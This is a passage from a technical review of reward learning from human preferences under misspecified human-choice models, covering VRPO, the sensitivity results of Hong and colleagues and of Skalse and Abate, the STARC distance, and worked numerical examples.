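*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) allows for both kinds of misspecification, a wrong model of choice and a reward class that is too small. Its method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), makes the estimate of the pseudo-true reward less noisy but doesn't change the pseudo-true reward itself.

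VRPO first trains an auxiliary model that predicts preferences more flexibly, for example one that takes both responses together and needs no scalar reward. It then fits the ordinary reward model with a loss made of three terms:

1. the usual loss on the human labels,
2. minus the loss that the auxiliary model expects on the same pairs,
3. plus the loss that the auxiliary model expects on fresh pairs from the reference policy.

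If the reference policy generated the data, the second and third terms cancel on average, whether or not the auxiliary model is accurate, so the minimiser is still the pseudo-true reward. When the auxiliary model is accurate, the extra terms remove the noise from the random draw of pairs. This noise is the (p − q)² part of J in the sandwich formula. It is zero if the reward model is right, so VRPO has no large-sample advantage in that case.

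In the three-response example, VRPO with a perfect auxiliary model lowers the variance of the estimated gap between B and A from 8.9/n to 8.2/n. B's estimated lead therefore reaches about two standard errors after roughly 1,500 comparisons instead of 1,600, but VRPO still ranks B above A.

The theorem on policies has the same limitation. Ye and colleagues write the expected shortfall in reward as the sum of a constant, a variance term and a smaller remainder. VRPO doesn't change the constant, which is the shortfall of the policy at the pseudo-true parameters. Lower variance is guaranteed to reduce the shortfall only if the true expected reward curves downwards at those parameters. That holds near a maximum, but under misspecification the pseudo-true parameters generally don't maximise the true reward.

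The experimental gains were larger than this theory would suggest. On HH-RLHF, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o-mini chose VRPO's responses over DPO's in 78% to 81% of cases across five sampling temperatures. The improvement on a summarisation dataset was modest, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between their reference policy and the one that generated the data.

The HH-RLHF result doesn't show that lower variance caused VRPO's gain. VRPO used a hinge loss there, which penalises a comparison only while the chosen response's lead is below a fixed margin and has a different minimiser from the likelihood loss. The hinge loss alone doesn't explain the gain, because DPO with a hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO. But the auxiliary model may have improved training in ways that the large-sample theory leaves out.

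## How far errors in the human model carry over to the reward

No model of human choice is exactly right, so the pseudo-true reward usually differs somewhat from the true one. This would matter little if a nearly correct model always gave a nearly correct reward. Most work on this question comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a learner infers a reward from a demonstrator's behaviour. A comparison is a demonstration with a single action, the rater's choice between two responses. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, conclude that better human models generally lead to better rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward.

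### A nearly correct model with a useless fit

Hong and colleagues describe the reward with parameters θ. For each θ, a human model gives the probability of every action in every state. The demonstrator follows the true model π*, but the learner fits θ by maximum likelihood under an assumed model π̃. They measure the error in the human model as the KL divergence between the two models.

Theorem 2 gives the pessimistic result for continuous actions. For any dataset, any assumed model and any ε > 0, there is a demonstrator who diverges from the assumed model by less than ε in every state and at every θ, but whose true parameters are far from the fitted ones.

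The proof starts from a fixed dataset and its fit θ̃, then sets the true parameter θ* far from θ̃. The true model differs from the assumed model only at θ*, where it has a higher probability density on tiny intervals around the recorded actions. Those actions are then most probable at θ* under the true model, but fitting the assumed model still gives θ̃. The divergence between the two models stays small because the intervals contain very little total probability.

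In an example close to the one in the paper, an action is a number between 0 and 1. The reward favours low actions when θ is near 0 and high actions when θ is near 1. The only recorded action is 0.99, so the fitted θ is near 1. The true θ is near 0, but the demonstrator's action density is about a billion times higher than the model's on an interval 10^(−12) wide around 0.99. The KL divergence between the demonstrator's action distribution and the model's at the true θ is only about 0.01.

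The theorem as printed gives a lower bound on the squared error of half the largest squared distance between any two parameters. This bound can't hold if the fit lies at the midpoint of the range, because no parameter is then further away than half the range. The argument does support a constant of one quarter instead of one half.

The construction also depends on choosing the quirk after seeing the data. This demonstrator picks an action in the special interval about once in 1,700 decisions, so a longer record would move the fit back towards 0. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely in practice. It doesn't carry over to comparisons, because a pair has only two possible answers and neither can have both a huge density and a negligible probability.

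### A bound under strong log-concavity

Theorem 3 assumes that the log-probability of every action bends downwards in θ at least as sharply as −(c/2)‖θ‖², for some c > 0. This is strong log-concavity. Under this assumption,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence between π* and π̃ at θ*.

The average on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits. Hong and colleagues define θ* as the best fit of the true model to the same dataset, so the bound does not include sampling error.

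Their proof applies the curvature condition to the losses under both models and adds the results. This bounds the squared error by 2/c times the difference between two averages of log(π*/π̃) over the data, the one at θ* minus the one at θ̃. The average at θ* becomes the KL divergence in the theorem. The average at θ̃ isn't a KL divergence and can be negative, because the actions come from π* at θ*. The proof nevertheless treats it as a KL divergence and drops it on the grounds that a KL divergence is never negative.

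With unlimited data, a simpler argument gives the same bound. Let K(θ) be the average KL divergence between the demonstrator's actual behaviour and the assumed model's predictions at θ. The expected loss is K(θ) plus a constant, and θ̃ minimises it. If this expected loss has curvature of at least c, then

(c/2) · ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ K(θ*) − K(θ̃) ≤ K(θ*).

The true model no longer has to be log-concave, and the assumed model needs enough curvature only on average.

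A developer can use repeated labels to estimate K(θ̃), the misfit that remains after training, but can't estimate K(θ*), because that requires knowing the true reward. Suppose raters add 0.5 to the reward of any long answer, as in the section on sources of misspecification. The Bradley–Terry model fits their labels perfectly, so K(θ̃) is zero. But when a long and a short answer are equally good, the true reward implies an even split, while raters choose the long one 62% of the time, so K(θ*) is 0.030. The bound on the reward error is then 0.51, and the actual error is 0.5.

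### The condition applied to comparisons

For a linear reward, the log-likelihood of one comparison is log σ(θ·u), where u is the difference between the two feature vectors. This function is curved only in the direction of u. With two or more features, changing θ in a direction perpendicular to u leaves the log-likelihood the same, so no positive c satisfies the condition in Theorem 3.

The averaged version avoids this problem if the compared pairs cover every direction. Its constant c is at least the curvature constant times the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance matrix. When each response has its own reward, the spectral gap replaces that eigenvalue. The bound is therefore weaker when coverage is poor or rewards are large.

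The table gives the bound on the length of the error vector for four responses when K(θ*) is 0.001, which is roughly the divergence between win probabilities of 52% and 50%.

| Largest permitted reward gap | Curvature constant | Error bound, all six pairs compared | Error bound, chain of three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
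| 6 | 0.0025 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

The bound's growth with reward scale reflects real growth in the error, not just slack in the proof. If the true gap for a pair is 5 but raters choose as the model predicts for a gap of 6, the divergence is only 0.0018, yet the fitted gap is off by 1, compared with a bound of 1.2.

With rewards between 0 and 1, an error in win probability translates into a much smaller error in the reward gap. Wu and colleagues bound the slope of the logistic function below by 1/(2e), or 0.18, for these rewards. Their lemma then multiplies the squared error in win probability by 2e, about 5.4, to bound the squared error in the reward gap. Because the errors are squared, the slope must be squared too, so the factor should be 4e², about 30.

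With a linear reward, the log-likelihood is concave, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which concavity fails. On a grid of nine cells, moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of moving up falls and then rises as θ grows. The log-likelihood may also not be concave for neural reward models, because their scores aren't linear in their weights.

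### The gridworld and Lunar Lander experiments

Hong and colleagues also tested whether realistic biases produce the failure in Theorem 2. Each of their three gridworlds had a goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava that trapped the agent. The agent slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip, and others were myopic, discounting later rewards too heavily.

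In the plots, larger biases led to larger divergences between the models, and when the divergence was small, the reward error was also small. Hong and colleagues computed the visits to each state exactly, so sampling noise did not affect these results.

They also prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, the number by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. For discount factors g₁ and g₂, A actions and rewards of at most R, the bound is

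2AR · |g₁ − g₂| / ((1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)).

The bounds are too large to be useful here. In the gridworld, which has five actions and a maximum reward of 3, discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97 give a bound of 500. A similar bound covers false beliefs about how actions change the state. The experiments are therefore better evidence than these formulas that moderate biases cause moderate harm.

In the Lunar Lander game, the unknown parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who misjudged the engine's power and others who had not finished learning to play. Each dataset had 10,000 observations. The reward error again rose with the divergence.

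For the human test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing and trained a policy to imitate the pooled trajectories. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then moved the assumed model in steps from a near-optimal policy to the imitation policy, and the error in the pad's inferred position fell.

This is encouraging, but the experiments used the imitation policy itself as the "true" human model, so the assumed model was exactly right at the last step. Developers have no exactly correct human model to work towards. Each experiment also had only one unknown number to estimate, so none tested what happens when the data don't determine some combinations of parameters.

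### Robustness and distance in Skalse and Abate's analysis

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. Let f be the assumed model and g the true one. The learner sees the policy g(R*) exactly, as if it had unlimited data, and finds a reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). They call f ε-robust to g if every such R is within ε of the true reward R*. The definition also requires that f determines the reward to within ε when f is correct, that f can produce every policy g produces, and that the two models differ.

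The definition requires that f can produce g's policies, which excludes some important cases involving comparison data. If raters' log-odds for A over B and for B over C don't sum to their log-odds for A over C, no Bradley–Terry reward reproduces their choices, so the definition doesn't apply. It does apply to the length bonus, where the model fits the choices perfectly but recovers the wrong reward.

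The distance they use is called STARC, and one computes it in three steps:

1. Take all rewards that differ from the given one only in ways that shift every policy's value equally, and pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide that reward by its length, unless the length is zero.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results.

A distance of 0 means both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards, whose rescaled versions are at right angles, are about 0.71 apart. Up to constants, the STARC distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, with regret measured as a share of the range between the best and worst policies.

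For a single prompt, the first step subtracts the mean reward. Rewards of (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) then have a STARC distance of 0, although their Euclidean distance after centring is 1.4. Rewards of (0.01, 0, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0, 0.01) have a Euclidean distance of 0.03 but a STARC distance of 1. STARC therefore suits a policy that picks the top-scoring response, but it misses differences that matter under a fixed KL penalty, where doubling all rewards changes the best policy.

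### Which models tolerate which errors

In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied when the learned reward has exactly the right optimal policies, or ranks all policies in exactly the right order, under three assumed models of the demonstrator. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's long-run value. A causal-entropy demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions.

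| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong temperature |
| Causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |
| Optimality | None | None |

Boltzmann rationality is the least sensitive to errors of the three. As in the Bradley–Terry model, a wrong temperature rescales the reward, which leaves its ranking unchanged.

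The 2024 paper replaces exact agreement with STARC distance, but the results remain pessimistic. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model's policy changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce a reward at a distance of nearly 1. In the simplest cases, raters are nearly indifferent between two responses. If the true reward gap is 0.01, the better response wins 50.25% of the time, and a shift of half a percentage point in the raters' choices reverses the order. The reversal loses only 0.01 in reward, but its STARC distance is the maximum possible because STARC measures loss relative to the range of rewards.

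### The discount factor and the dynamics

For tasks with several steps, even a slightly wrong discount factor can make the guarantee fail. Suppose a traveller can go from the start to the exit directly or through a middle state, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99. An altered reward adds 990 for entering the middle state and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. At 0.99, these changes cancel, so the original and altered rewards predict the same behaviour and the learner can't distinguish them. At 0.98, the changes add 10 to the value of the route through the middle state.

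A smaller difference between the discount factors only requires larger offsetting rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models therefore can't guarantee any STARC distance below 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on the next state. Limiting the size of rewards doesn't help, because dividing all of them by 1,000 leaves the STARC distance the same.

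False beliefs about the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state, have a similar effect. Suppose the learner thinks an action succeeds 50% of the time, while the demonstrator thinks it succeeds 60%. Adding 100 to the reward for success and subtracting 100 from the reward for failure leaves the action's expected reward unchanged under the learner's belief, but raises it by 20 under the demonstrator's.

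These two results matter for conversations with many turns and for agents that act over time. A single answer to a prompt has no later step to discount and no uncertain next state, so only the result about near-indifference applies to ordinary comparisons between single answers.

### Why the conclusions differ

Hong and colleagues rule out the offsetting rewards in these examples by assumption. Such rewards leave every action probability unchanged, so the likelihood is flat in their direction and c is zero, while Theorem 3 requires c above zero and a unique best fit. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best fit, and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined. The objection is fair for an unrestricted reward over many steps, but weaker when the learner knows most of the reward in advance, as in the gridworlds. Skalse and Abate note that restricting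 the possible rewards may remove their counterexamples.

Another difference between the two papers is that Theorem 3 bounds the error for one true reward, weighted by the states the demonstrator visits, whereas ε-robustness has to hold for every reward in the class. Their distance measures disagree most when rewards are close to zero. Reversing a near-tie is a small error under Hong and colleagues' measure but a maximal one under STARC.

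For comparisons on one prompt, a simple inequality connects the two distances. If r and r̂ are the true and fitted rewards after subtracting their means, and neither is zero, then

STARC distance ≤ ‖r̂ − r‖ / (‖r̂‖ + ‖r‖).

Suppose four responses have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, raters compare all six pairs equally often, and K(θ*) is 0.001. With permitted gaps up to 4, the reward error is at most 0.41 by the table above, so the STARC distance is at most 0.10. If the rewards were 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with permitted gaps up to 1, the same misspecification would allow a STARC distance of up to 0.38.

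A nearly correct choice model therefore gives a nearly correct reward for single responses if the comparisons cover the responses well and the rewards are neither very large nor close to zero. For behaviour over many steps, the developer also has to restrict the reward enough to rule out changes that cancel each other out.

### Biased demonstrators and demonstrators who are still learning

Human behaviour departs from the standard models in known ways. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically, meaning that their discount rate falls with the delay, whereas the standard models assume a constant rate. People are also often sensitive to risk, while the standard models assume that they maximise expected reward. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that ignoring such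 biases can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model of human behaviour reduces them. This agrees with the experiments of Hong and colleagues.

Learning the biases from the same data is difficult. Skalse and Abate describe a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that you can't separate a person's reward from their biases by preferring simple explanations. For example, someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves just like someone who perfectly minimises its negative. Comparisons have the same ambiguity, because reversing both the reward and the link function leaves the win probabilities unchanged. The method for unknown links rules out this reversal by requiring an increasing link.

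Comparisons avoid at least one source of error in demonstrations, because the developer knows which two responses the rater saw. With demonstrations, a learner may be wrong about which options the demonstrator had, and Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that this mistake can be catastrophic.

Some demonstrators are still learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that the reward can't always be recovered from a demonstrator whose average regret vanishes over time. Such a demonstrator may learn to avoid bad actions without showing which of them is worse. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, the paper can bound the largest reward error in terms of how often the demonstrator visits each state. But perfect Boltzmann behaviour requires accurate knowledge of every action's value, which a beginner lacks. The partly trained Lunar Lander players were an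 easier case because the reward learner only had to infer the landing pad's position.

### Extensions to preference data

Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about comparisons of behaviour over many steps. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) focuses on false labels, which may come from mistakes, deliberate attacks or trajectories that look very similar. It aims to learn the reward without knowing which labels are false. This addresses individual wrong answers but not a bias shared by all raters, which affects every label.

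*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* assumes a correct Bradley–Terry model but allows the model of the dynamics to be wrong. The learner uses the dynamics model to estimate a hidden state, such as what a user wants, so errors in that model become errors in the features the reward depends on. The paper's bound on the reward error, from the first section, only seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's result on dynamics, because the paper restricts the reward to a constrained weighted sum of features and bounds the error in the weights, not in the ranking of policies.

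The bound also needs the hidden state to forget its past quickly. Let κ be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from two different states under the same action, and let κ′ be the corresponding overlap between their observations. The theorem requires

α = (1 − κ)(4 − 3κ′) < 1.

The errors from each step then add up to at most 1/(1 − α) times the one-step bound. With κ = 0.7 and κ′ = 0.5, this factor is 4. With κ = 0.5 and the same κ′, α is 1.25 and the theorem gives no guarantee. A user's goal that stays fixed throughout a conversation gives κ = 0, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

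A reward error that is small on the training data can grow during policy optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the fitted reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature. If the two are correlated in the preference data but not in deployment, the policy can shift towards responses that have the feature but are less acceptable. In one of the paper's examples, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive.

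For example, suppose users accept response A 90% of the time and response B 50% of the time, but only B has the spurious feature. If the fitted reward gives equal weight to acceptability and the feature, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.75. A reference policy that chooses each response half the time has an acceptance rate of 70%. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the best policy for this reward chooses B 95% of the time, and the acceptance rate falls to 52%.
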